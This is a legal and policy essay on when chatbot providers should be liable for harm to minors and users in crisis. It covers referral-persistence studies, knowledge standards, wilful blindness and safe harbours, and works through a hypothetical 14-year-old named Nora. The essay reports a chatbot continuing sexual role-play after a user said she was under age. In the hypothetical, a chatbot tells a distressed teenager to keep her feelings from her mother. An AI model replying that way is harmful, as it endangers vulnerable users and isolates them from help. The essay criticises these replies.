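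For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined every referral, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

Almost every chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, as California's law would require of a companion chatbot, but they differed greatly in how long they continued after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. In each of the five product lines with two versions in the test, the newer version stopped sooner.

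One would not expect this if legal pressure were making providers repeat hotline numbers more and more often. Most chatbots also did not try to end the conversation. Excluding the three most persistent, they offered to continue in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. The researchers could not explain the trend, and they tested the models without the instructions and safety systems of a consumer app. OpenAI's teen accounts also named hotlines less often after their August 2026 update.

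Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent in referring users to help, asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely repeated the referral. Chatbots that stopped referring users sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Suicide-prevention training for laypeople treats that question as central, but nobody has tested which approach leads more chatbot users to get help.

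A law that requires a referral can change the first reply without affecting the rest of the conversation. Negligence law covers every reply, but providers don't yet have a published standard for how many times to repeat a referral.

### Whether chatbots relieve distress or add to it

If chatbots mostly help people, restricting them would deprive many people of that help. Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. Techdirt concedes that the Replika data are a few years old and self-reported. The study may also have missed the users harmed most, because they had stopped using the chatbot or died.

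Broader reviews are less favourable. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies found companions reduced loneliness, while a long-running experiment linked heavier chatbot use to more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less time with other people. Heavy use may cause loneliness or result from it. The average effect is also little guide to how a service should answer someone who has stated a plan to die, which is where a liability rule would matter most.

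### What Character.AI did under pressure

Character.AI is an example of how a provider may respond to lawsuits over children. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 the company said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats to two hours a day. Teenagers kept access to features such as games and short videos. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reports that the chief executive acknowledged some teenagers might move to other chatbots.

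The ban removed the risk that families had sued over, at least for children the company could identify. Child-safety advocates praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age checks. It is not known how many teenagers stopped using chatbots and how many switched to a service with weaker safeguards.

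Some teenagers quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* supported limits on sexual content but thought abrupt, total bans took away emotional and creative support. One stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers. Another told a chatbot they were under age, but it continued with sexual role-play, which is the kind of conduct a liability rule ought to stop.

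Do and colleagues studied what happens when companies suddenly change or withdraw AI companions. They catalogued 30 such events, including the Character.AI ban, and attributed half to safety or regulatory pressures. For 19 events, they analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments, comparing each community before and after the change with unrelated communities, such as one about films.

The odds that a post contained suicidal expression rose by 11.5% immediately after an average event. If 2% of posts contained it before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The estimate is uncertain, and the plausible range runs from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise. The increase was larger when the event cut off the relationship itself, and loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations.

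These figures come from software that classified two weeks of Reddit posts, not from clinical diagnoses, and people mourning a lost companion may use language that resembles suicidal distress. The results still suggest that removing a chatbot is not always safe, and that a provider can reduce the harm by letting users save or continue what they had.

Liability may also put a company out of business. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company attributes its bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. If the platform closes, its adult users will lose their companions too.

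### The incentive not to look

An actual-knowledge test can reward a provider for detecting less. Suppose two services each have 1,500 users in crisis in one week. The first has a detector that identifies 1,350 of them, and the service replies badly to 10% of those users. The second has no detector. Each service has a 30% chance of replying badly to any user in crisis it hasn't identified.

The service with the detector replies badly to 180 users, 135 whom it flagged and 45 whom it missed. The other service replies badly to 450. The table shows how many of these replies could expose each provider to liability if a court treats a flag as knowledge and expects a reasonable detector to find 90% of users in crisis.

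| Rule | Provider with a detector | Provider without one |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | 135 | 0 |
| Should have known | 135 | 405 |
| Liability without regard to knowledge | 180 | 450 |
| Complete liability shield | 0 | 0 |

Most bad replies would not lead to an injury or a lawsuit, but the comparison shows how each test affects providers' incentives. Under an actual-knowledge test, the safer provider, which looks for signs that a user is a minor or in crisis, bears all the liability risk. A "should have known" test shifts most of that risk to the provider that does not look.

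That correction depends on how much detection courts expect. If they thought a reasonable detector would find only 30% of users in crisis, the provider without one would be exposed for 135 replies, the same as its careful rival. Below 30%, the provider without a detector would again be exposed for fewer replies than its rival. If few companies look for users in crisis, the expected standard could stay low for a while, although a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

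If courts instead decided that a company does not know about something only its software has flagged, neither provider would be liable under an actual-knowledge test. Providers would then have an incentive to stop employees from reading the flags, which would remove the human review that catches false alarms.

Companies also respond to influences other than liability. OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis and introduced age prediction while California's law still required that an operator "knows" a user is a minor. Both steps made it harder for the company to claim it did not know about these users. Smaller companies with less of a reputation to protect may be more tempted to avoid finding out.

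The drawback of a "should have known" test is that providers would have to analyse everyone's conversations to find the few users in crisis. Miers and Yeh argue that people speak candidly to chatbots partly because providers generally don't contact the police. Users who expect monitoring may say less, which would make crises harder to detect. Stored records can also outlast the company that promised to protect them. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt* (2026) reports that Character.AI's bankruptcy has raised questions about what will happen to millions of users' private conversations.

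The test can also encourage over-caution. The family of a child the provider mistook for an adult can sue, but an adult wrongly moved to the teenage version usually has no claim worth bringing. A provider that considers only its legal exposure would therefore restrict many adults to identify a few more children. The risk of losing adult customers would limit this, but probably less for free users.

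### Homicides after states adopted a duty to warn

The closest parallel whose effects have been measured is the law on when a therapist must or may warn someone a patient has threatened. Many states adopted such rules after the California courts decided *Tarasoff*. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) tested whether they affected homicides. States adopted them at different times and in different forms, so some states could serve as a comparison for others.

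*Doing Their Duty* concludes that mandatory duty-to-warn laws caused homicides to rise. Edwards used a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states, such as one always having more violence than another, cannot produce the result by themselves. Edwards suggests that patients who knew a therapist might report them avoided treatment that would have prevented violence.

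The finding suggests that a safety duty can have the opposite of its intended effect, but it is not conclusive. States did not adopt these laws at random, and a state reacting to rising violence might have seen more homicides anyway. Most killers are not patients whom a therapist has judged dangerous, so an effect big enough to appear in statewide figures is surprising. The homicide figures also don't show why the change happened. Patients may have stayed away, or therapists may have refused to take on people who seemed dangerous.

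The parallel with therapy is strongest for a rule that requires providers to alert parents or the police. A user who fears that a chatbot will report him can close the app more easily than a patient can leave therapy. The parallel is weaker for a rule about replies, because a provider can make them gentler or more careful without disclosing anything to anyone. Avoiding a chatbot may also have a different effect from avoiding therapy, since the person might confide in a friend instead, or in nobody.

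### Targeted safeguards and parental tools

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), an analyst at the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), proposes an alternative to a general duty of care. Ambrose argues that such a duty is too vague, and that companies afraid of lawsuits would make it harder for minors to find help with mental health, eating disorders or sexuality.

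ITIF's plan starts with a "child flag" that parents can turn on once for a whole device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content. Companies would also offer better parental controls and follow crisis-referral protocols. Ambrose praises the protocol in California's SB 243, the law that Miers and Yeh blame for hotline spam. Ambrose opposes universal age checks, bans for minors and time limits set by law.

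The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, takes a similar approach. It would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) says the bill would also require safe design choices. Ambrose supports the parental controls but objects to collecting logs of children's chats, because some children discuss things that would be unsafe to reveal at home.

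Parental tools help only when parents know what to control. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in parents' and teenagers' Reddit communities and found that parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often. Among posts that named a platform, 62% of the teenagers' posts named Character.AI, compared with 40% of the parents'. Families who post on Reddit are not typical, but the gap is a problem for any tool that parents must set up app by app.

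A device-wide flag would reach apps the parent has never heard of. But it is optional, so a child whose parents never turn it on looks the same to an app as an adult. None of these parental tools would help an adult in crisis such as Zane Shamblin or compensate a family after a death. They could work alongside liability, since a provider that ignored a child flag would find it hard to claim it had no reason to know the user's age.

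### Liability shields

Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider protecting providers from lawsuits the way Section 230 protects websites. Techdirt supports a "targeted" shield for mental health support and bases its case on the 1995 Prodigy decision, which led to Section 230. It argues that lawyers will advise a company against trying to help users if doing so makes the company easier to sue.

The Prodigy problem arises when looking creates liability and not looking avoids it. A shield removes the problem by protecting everyone, as the last row of the table shows, but it also removes the legal reward for acting on a flag. A "should have known" test addresses the problem by allowing companies to be held liable even if they did not look. One reader of the Techdirt article commented that a physical product that sometimes persuaded people to kill themselves would be withdrawn from sale at once,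 however useful others found it. The comment ignores what those other users would lose, but it is a fair objection to complete immunity.

Kaveladze and colleagues suggest a safe harbour for developers who can show that their product follows design guidelines for crisis support, with independent auditors checking compliance. Under such guidelines, a chatbot would ask directly about risk, stay in the conversation while making a referral, and help the user prepare to contact someone. This would reward developers for better replies rather than fewer conversations. But the guidelines would be hard to write because clinicians still disagree about what a good reply is in many situations. If companies had too much influence over the guidelines, the safe harbour could protect mediocre practice.

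After *Tarasoff*, many states gave therapists this kind of protection, limiting their liability if they took specified steps when a patient made a serious threat against an identifiable victim. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* described California's steps as making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and notifying the police, and noted that there had been little research on how such laws worked in practice. A court can check whether a therapist called the police much more easily than whether a chatbot's reply late in a long conversation was good enough.

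## What would a workable rule have to specify?

A rule for chat services has to cover more than the statutes on therapists' warnings do, because it is often unclear whether the company has recognised anything. It needs to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, whether the company must look for warning signs, how it must respond to them, and who has to prove what in court.

A hypothetical case can test each choice. Nora is 14. She signs up to a general chat service and gives a date of birth that makes her 19. She uses a tablet that her father set up for himself, so the device sends an adult age signal. Over six weeks she asks for help with ninth-grade biology, complains about her teachers and mentions that her mother collects her from school. The service's memory stores "in ninth grade", and the service uses this to adjust its explanations to her level. In one reply, it tells her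 that she has a lot on her plate for a ninth-grader.

Over the same weeks her messages get darker. She sleeps badly, stops seeing her friends and writes that she is tired of everything, but she never mentions suicide or self-harm. A classifier scores every message for signs of crisis. Her average score triples, but no single message reaches the level that alerts a reviewer, and no employee reads the chats. One evening she asks whether to tell her mother how bad she feels, and the chatbot advises her to keep it between the two of them. A few days later she harms herself. She survives, and her parents sue.

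### Whose knowledge is the company's?

A company knows things only through its people and its records, so the law needs rules for when their knowledge counts as the company's. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law on people who act for others, a company normally has notice of any fact that an employee knows or has reason to know, if the fact matters to that employee's duties. If a safety reviewer had read Nora's chats, the company would have known what was in them even if he told nobody. The answer is less clear for an engineer who saw one of her messages while repairing a database, since users' ages have little to do with his job.

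The rule that an employee's knowledge counts as the employer's does not fit software. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), an article on how courts can trace fault through AI systems, quotes the Restatement's definition of agency as a relationship between one "person" and another. A classifier is not a person, so it has no knowledge to attribute to the company that uses it.

The Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted to govern sales and other business dealings, offers a more useful model. Under the Code, an organisation that receives information has notice of it from the time due diligence would have brought it to the right employee's attention. Due diligence means keeping "reasonable routines" for passing on significant information. A chatbot law could borrow this test, so that a provider could not defend itself merely by showing that no employee had read the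 information.

A rule could also consider how the company used the fact. When Colorado's attorney general decides whether a company wilfully disregarded a consumer's age, one factor is whether the company had categorised her as a minor for purposes such as advertising, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *CPA changes address consent for minors’ use of addictive features*. By the same reasoning, a service that uses Nora's grade to choose its explanations should not be able to deny knowing her grade when her safety is at issue. The provider could still show that the stored fact was wrong, for example because a parent had been asking on a child's behalf.

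A provider might respond by storing less. California's SB 1119 turns off memory of past conversations for minors by default, but in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, its definition of that memory excludes information necessary to ensure the child's safety. A provider could therefore keep a note of Nora's probable age and worsening mood and discard the rest.

The model's remark about a ninth-grader is weaker evidence than the stored grade, because models repeat what users type and the same remark could appear in a story about a schoolgirl. A rule could treat the remark as a flag that the provider's age system has to check. That rule would have required a check in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, where ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13 while the account stayed on adult settings.

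A rule that uses classifier scores would have to specify what score counts as knowledge that a user is a minor. A fixed number in a statute would not work, because the same score is stronger evidence on a homework service, where more users are minors, than on a tax service. If the rule relied on the provider's own alert level, the provider could avoid knowledge by raising that level. The law could instead refer to measured accuracy and treat a provider as knowing that a user is a minor once its system places her in a group most of whose members are minors. This matches the usual civil standard of proof, more likely than not.

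Few crisis scores would pass this test, because most crisis flags are wrong. A rule could still require the provider to respond to a flag with an easy step, such as asking the user a question.

Many small app companies buy their model, and sometimes the scoring, from a larger company. Mukherjee and Chang mention an OpenAI tool that returns a confidence score for each category of harmful content. The twelve state laws put their duties on the company that offers the chatbot, so a score should count as that company's information if the tool returned it to the app, but not if the larger company kept it to itself.

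### When one system holds the age and another the distress

Nora's grade was in the memory system and her rising scores were in the safety system, and nothing connected the two. American courts disagree about whether a company that holds facts separately like this counts as knowing them in combination.

The best-known case in favour of combining employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them, and the appeals court approved the instruction. In a passage that Mukherjee and Chang quote, the court reasoned that "Corporations compartmentalize knowledge".

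The federal appeals court in Washington took a narrower view in 2010, in the case of a contractor accused of knowingly making false claims to the government. It rejected an instruction that let jurors combine several employees' innocent knowledge to conclude that the company had acted knowingly. Employees can together know every part of a fact without any of them knowing the whole, and it seems wrong to call that a guilty mind.

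This objection is strong in criminal law and weaker when a family seeks compensation. Negligence law does not need the doctrine, because a jury can ask whether a reasonable provider would have connected its two systems. The doctrine matters more under a statute that uses only the word "knows". Nora's parents would then have to persuade a court to extend collective knowledge from a bank's employees to a provider's databases, which goes well beyond what the bank case decided.

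### How much evasion wilful blindness requires

The facts of *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) show how deliberately a defendant has to avoid the truth before a court treats its ignorance as knowledge. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought a deep fryer in Hong Kong made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer had no American patent markings, and Pentalpha's chief executive knew that products made for foreign markets usually lacked them. The company then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's.

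The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha's conduct was wilful blindness but rejected the lower court's looser test of deliberate indifference to a known risk. A chat provider would behave like Pentalpha if it suspected that many of its users were children, commissioned an audit of their ages and withheld the chats from the auditor.

Nora's provider did not do this. Its alert threshold was too high to catch her, but a provider may set a high threshold to spare other users false alarms. The same choice can be evasive or prudent, depending on the reason for it. A rule could require providers to record, whenever they set a threshold, how many minors or people in crisis each option would miss and how many other users it would flag. A court could then compare the provider's explanation with the figures the provider had at the time.

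### Whether the power to predict counts as knowledge

Mukherjee and Chang propose a broader basis for attribution, using features of an AI system as evidence of its maker's fault. What the system optimises for is evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of foresight, and its safeguards are evidence of care. On foresight, they compare the developer to a drug company, which cannot call a side effect unforeseeable if its own trials predicted it. The system's predictive design, they write, becomes "the measure of its creator's constructive knowledge".

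They find this foresight in the training data, which for a large language model includes many documents about known dangers, and in the system's own risk assessments, such as confidence scores and logged warnings.

Mukherjee and Chang cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) to answer the objection that other companies do no better. In that case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of what prudence requires. Mukherjee and Chang add that a developer is arguably in a weaker position than the tug owners, since it already has the warnings and ignores them.

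The argument is convincing for risk assessments. Courts have long accepted a manufacturer's internal safety studies as evidence of what it knew, and Nora's rising scores are a similar record. If the provider stored them, it will struggle to explain why it never looked at the trend.

A model's training data is a poor basis for deciding whether a company should have foreseen a harm. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every danger, including the warning signs of suicide. If that made harm foreseeable, nearly all harm would be foreseeable, and the test could not separate careful companies from careless ones.

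A system's ability to predict also depends on how the company uses it. A model reviewing all of Nora's chats after her injury would probably detect the decline, but it might detect the same decline in thousands of users who came to no harm. A court should therefore ask what a reasonably available system could have detected beforehand and how many false alarms it would have raised. The court should not look at the defendant's own system alone, because a company with a crude keyword filter would then be held to have known less than a rival that had built something better. *The T.J. Hooper* supports this approach, since the court judged the tugs by the radios they could have carried.

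### Whether the provider must look for signs

Some laws only require providers to act on information they already have. An "actual knowledge or willfully disregards" test does not require companies to investigate ages proactively, according to *Comment Letter Colorado Minor Privacy Protections Rulemaking* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Such a test can still be demanding if enough small signs add up. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Proposed Amendments to CPA Rules* (2025), no single factor is decisive and the attorney general considers the "totality of the circumstances". That helps Nora, whose age can be inferred only from many ordinary remarks, but it gives a provider little certainty about when it has seen enough evidence.

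A middle course follows *Ginsberg*, the 1968 case about magazines, and requires a provider to ask a user's age once it has reason to doubt that the user is an adult. Nora's service would have had to ask after perhaps the second or third mention of ninth grade. If she said she was helping her younger sister, the provider would have a temporary defence, but her remarks about her own teachers would soon contradict that answer. A law that adopts this approach must not also forbid providers to ask users' ages, as one proposed amendment to California's age-signal law might.

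The most demanding option is a duty to run a reasonable detection system even when there is no sign that a user is a minor or in crisis. California's SB 1119 comes close for age, although a signal that the user is an adult can end the inquiry. The bill borrows its standard from the state's 2024 social media law. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that, under proposed rules for that law, a company could rely on such a signal without making its own determination unless it had clear and convincing information that the user was under 18.

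Some invented figures show what this means for Nora. Suppose that 3% of users with an adult date of birth and an adult signal are really minors. Suppose also that a mention of one's ninth-grade homework is ten times as common among those minors as among the adults. The odds that such a user is a minor are the original odds multiplied by that ratio:

(3 ÷ 97) × 10 = 0.31, or a probability of about 24%

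If six weeks of remarks about homework, teachers and lifts from school are 100 times as common among minors as among adults, the odds that the user is a minor rise to about 3.1 to 1, a probability of 76%.

At 24%, a reasonable person would have grounds to ask Nora's age but would not conclude that she was a child. The provider would have reason to know at 76%, because a reasonable person would then reach that conclusion. But 76% may fall short of the clear and convincing information needed to override the signal, so the provider could have reason to know that Nora was a minor and also have a legal right to treat her as an adult.

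A drafter should settle this conflict deliberately. Letting the signal prevail gives companies certainty and spares adults from losing features because of a few misleading remarks. But the signal on Nora's tablet describes its main user, her father. California's legislators have considered this problem for streaming services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) notes that a child is unlikely to be the primary user of a device on which a family shares several accounts. One solution would be to let evidence that a user is more likely than not a minor override the signal for features such as sexual role-play, and to keep the higher standard for everything else.

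For crises, a rule would have to specify how much of a user's writing the provider must analyse. Scoring messages one at a time missed Nora entirely. Reviewing every user's whole history would probably catch more people like her, but it would seriously intrude on everyone's privacy. A rule could require a full-history review only for users whose recent messages have produced several low-level scores.

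### What to do at each level of confidence

A provider can respond to a possible crisis in many ways, and some do little harm when they are unnecessary. Let p be the probability that the user is in crisis, b the good that a response does if she is, and c the harm it does if she is not. The response is worth making when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when:

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If a needed question does 49 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the provider should ask whenever the probability that the question is needed is above 2%. If a message to a parent does as much good when needed as harm when not, the provider should send it only above 50%. If a needless police visit does three times as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is 75%. Nobody has measured these ratios, but every rule about crisis responses depends on some version of them. The table lists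 duties based on this idea that a statute could state.

| Evidence of a crisis | Response that would satisfy the duty | Harm if the provider is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One ambiguous remark | A gentler reply and an open question | A slightly odd moment in a chat |
| Several signs over days or weeks | A direct question about the user's safety, an offer of help, and a review of the conversations as a whole | Some annoyance, and a loss of privacy |
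| A trained reviewer confirms a serious concern | A message to a contact the user chose, or to a linked parent unless home may be unsafe | Exposure of something private, and possibly danger at home |
| A stated plan that seems imminent | A direct connection to a crisis line, and emergency services only if a reviewer agrees and nobody else can reach the user in time | A frightening or dangerous visit |

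The strongest step in SB 1119 is notifying a linked parent or connecting the child to a crisis line, not contacting the police. An operator that notifies a parent must also tell the child, and must have warned her beforehand that this could happen. Some children will say less if they know a parent may be told, but a child who discovers a secret report may never confide in the service again.

The provider's response can also vary with the likelihood that a user is a minor. If there is a 24% chance that Nora is a minor, the provider could ask her age before allowing any sexual role-play and otherwise leave her account alone. At 76%, it could move her to the teenage version until she shows that she is an adult. Closing her account would be unnecessary and would also cut her off from help with biology.

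Suppose a careful reviewer would have estimated a 15% chance that Nora was in crisis. Under the invented ratios, that justifies asking her directly whether she is safe, but not contacting her father. The reply telling her to keep her feelings from her mother was wrong at any probability, because encouraging her to talk would have done no harm even if she was only having a bad month. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures against replies that discourage a child from sharing health or safety concerns with an appropriate adult. A rule can impose this kind of duty without setting a probability threshold.

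### Nora's case under four rules

The table applies each rule to the facts the provider had before Nora harmed herself. Even with a finding of knowledge, her parents would still have to show that the reply was unreasonable and contributed to her injury.

| Rule | Her age | Her crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Probably not met. No employee knew, and in California the adult signal can count as knowledge that she is an adult | Not met. She stated no plan, and nobody read the chats |
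| Reason to know | Probably met, through the stored grade and weeks of remarks about school | Doubtful. Each message is ambiguous, though stored scores that tripled would help her parents |
| Should have known | Met, unless the provider asked her age and received a believable answer | A question for a jury, which would turn on what competent detectors could catch at the time |
| Protection of all users | No finding needed, although the adult signal may allow the provider to lift some limits | No finding needed for the reply itself, but still needed before the provider contacts anyone |

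Under a "should have known" standard, the evidence on Nora's crisis could support either side. Her parents would cite the models that did best in the multi-turn tests as proof of what was possible. The provider would reply that the tests did not count false alarms, and that a system sensitive enough to detect her crisis would also have flagged many teenagers who were only tired.

The last row is more complicated in California, where a provider that protects everyone may lift the default limits once it actually knows that a user is an adult. If an adult signal counts as that knowledge, the provider could lift those limits for Nora because of the signal from her father's tablet. The measures against harmful replies would still cover her, because the exception applies only to the default settings.

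If the provider had chosen instead to determine ages, the signal that she was an adult would probably have excluded her from all the new protections for children. That is a strong reason to apply the least burdensome protections to everyone, such as the requirement not to discourage a user from seeking help.

### Safe harbours, records and the burden of proof

SB 1119 has no general safe harbour. Its duties add to those under other law, so an operator that meets them all can still face a negligence suit. A drafter who wants to reward compliance can make it a complete defence or only evidence of reasonable care. American product liability law takes the second approach, under which courts consider compliance with safety regulations but don't treat it as decisive. Mukherjee and Chang would likewise let a developer rely on documented adherence to the federal government's voluntary framework for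 managing AI risks.

A complete defence should depend on measured performance rather than conditions that a company can meet on paper alone, as a Texas bar can by sending its staff on a course. California's proposed age rules, according to FPF's *California SB 976 Comment Letter* (2026), require each method to be "reasonably effective", consistent and testable. But a safe harbour would need a numerical limit, such as the share of 14-year-olds that a system may miss.

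The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes reports that could supply the evidence. A company would publish how well its method identifies minors, how it prevents cheating, and how often it tests and audits the method. It would also have to hear appeals. If it found that a user was a minor, it would have to apply that finding on both its website and its app. The department estimates that age assurance would cost the companies with the most users an average of $82,707 in the first year, which looks low for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

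Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect these rules by the end of 2026 and think largely the same methods would satisfy Colorado, so one safe harbour for age could work in both states. Under Colorado's draft, a provider's testing, monitoring and documentation also count in judging its safeguards. Tobey and colleagues think the final version could influence courts and regulators elsewhere.

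A crisis safe harbour could protect a provider whose tested detector missed a user in crisis, but it should not protect a reply that no clinician would defend. Nora's provider might then be excused for failing to recognise her decline but still be liable for advising her to hide it.

SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits, which could test whether a provider had earned such protection. The first is due by January 2029 for existing services, with further audits every two years. But companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

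Any safe harbour depends on records. SB 1119's duty to preserve conversations begins only when an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat or knows of a death or serious self-harm. Neither happened before Nora's injury, so the provider might have deleted the scores that showed her decline by the time her parents complained. A drafter could require providers to keep scores, thresholds and software versions for a year without keeping the chats. The scores alone reveal something about a person's mental state, so the law would also need to restrict who could see them.

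Finally, the rule must specify who has to prove what. A plaintiff normally has to prove every element of negligence, but a family cannot see inside the provider's systems. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts unless the defendant disproves it. If an AI system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

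The proposal puts the burden on the side that has the documents, but it presumes that the system caused the harm, and causation is often the hardest question after a suicide. Hilbert cites the American vaccine injury fund, which presumes causation and pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, without a finding that the vaccine was responsible. A tax on every dose pays for that fund, whereas the same presumption in an ordinary lawsuit would make a single provider pay for the deaths of people who were already in danger when they first opened the app.

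A fairer rule would still require the family to prove causation but would move the burden on detection to the provider. Nora's parents would have to prove what she wrote, what the service replied and how that reply contributed to her injury. The provider would have to explain why its age system never received the grade stored in its memory, and why a score that tripled in six weeks did not lead to a review. If the provider had failed to keep the records the law required, the jury could assume those records would have supported the parents.
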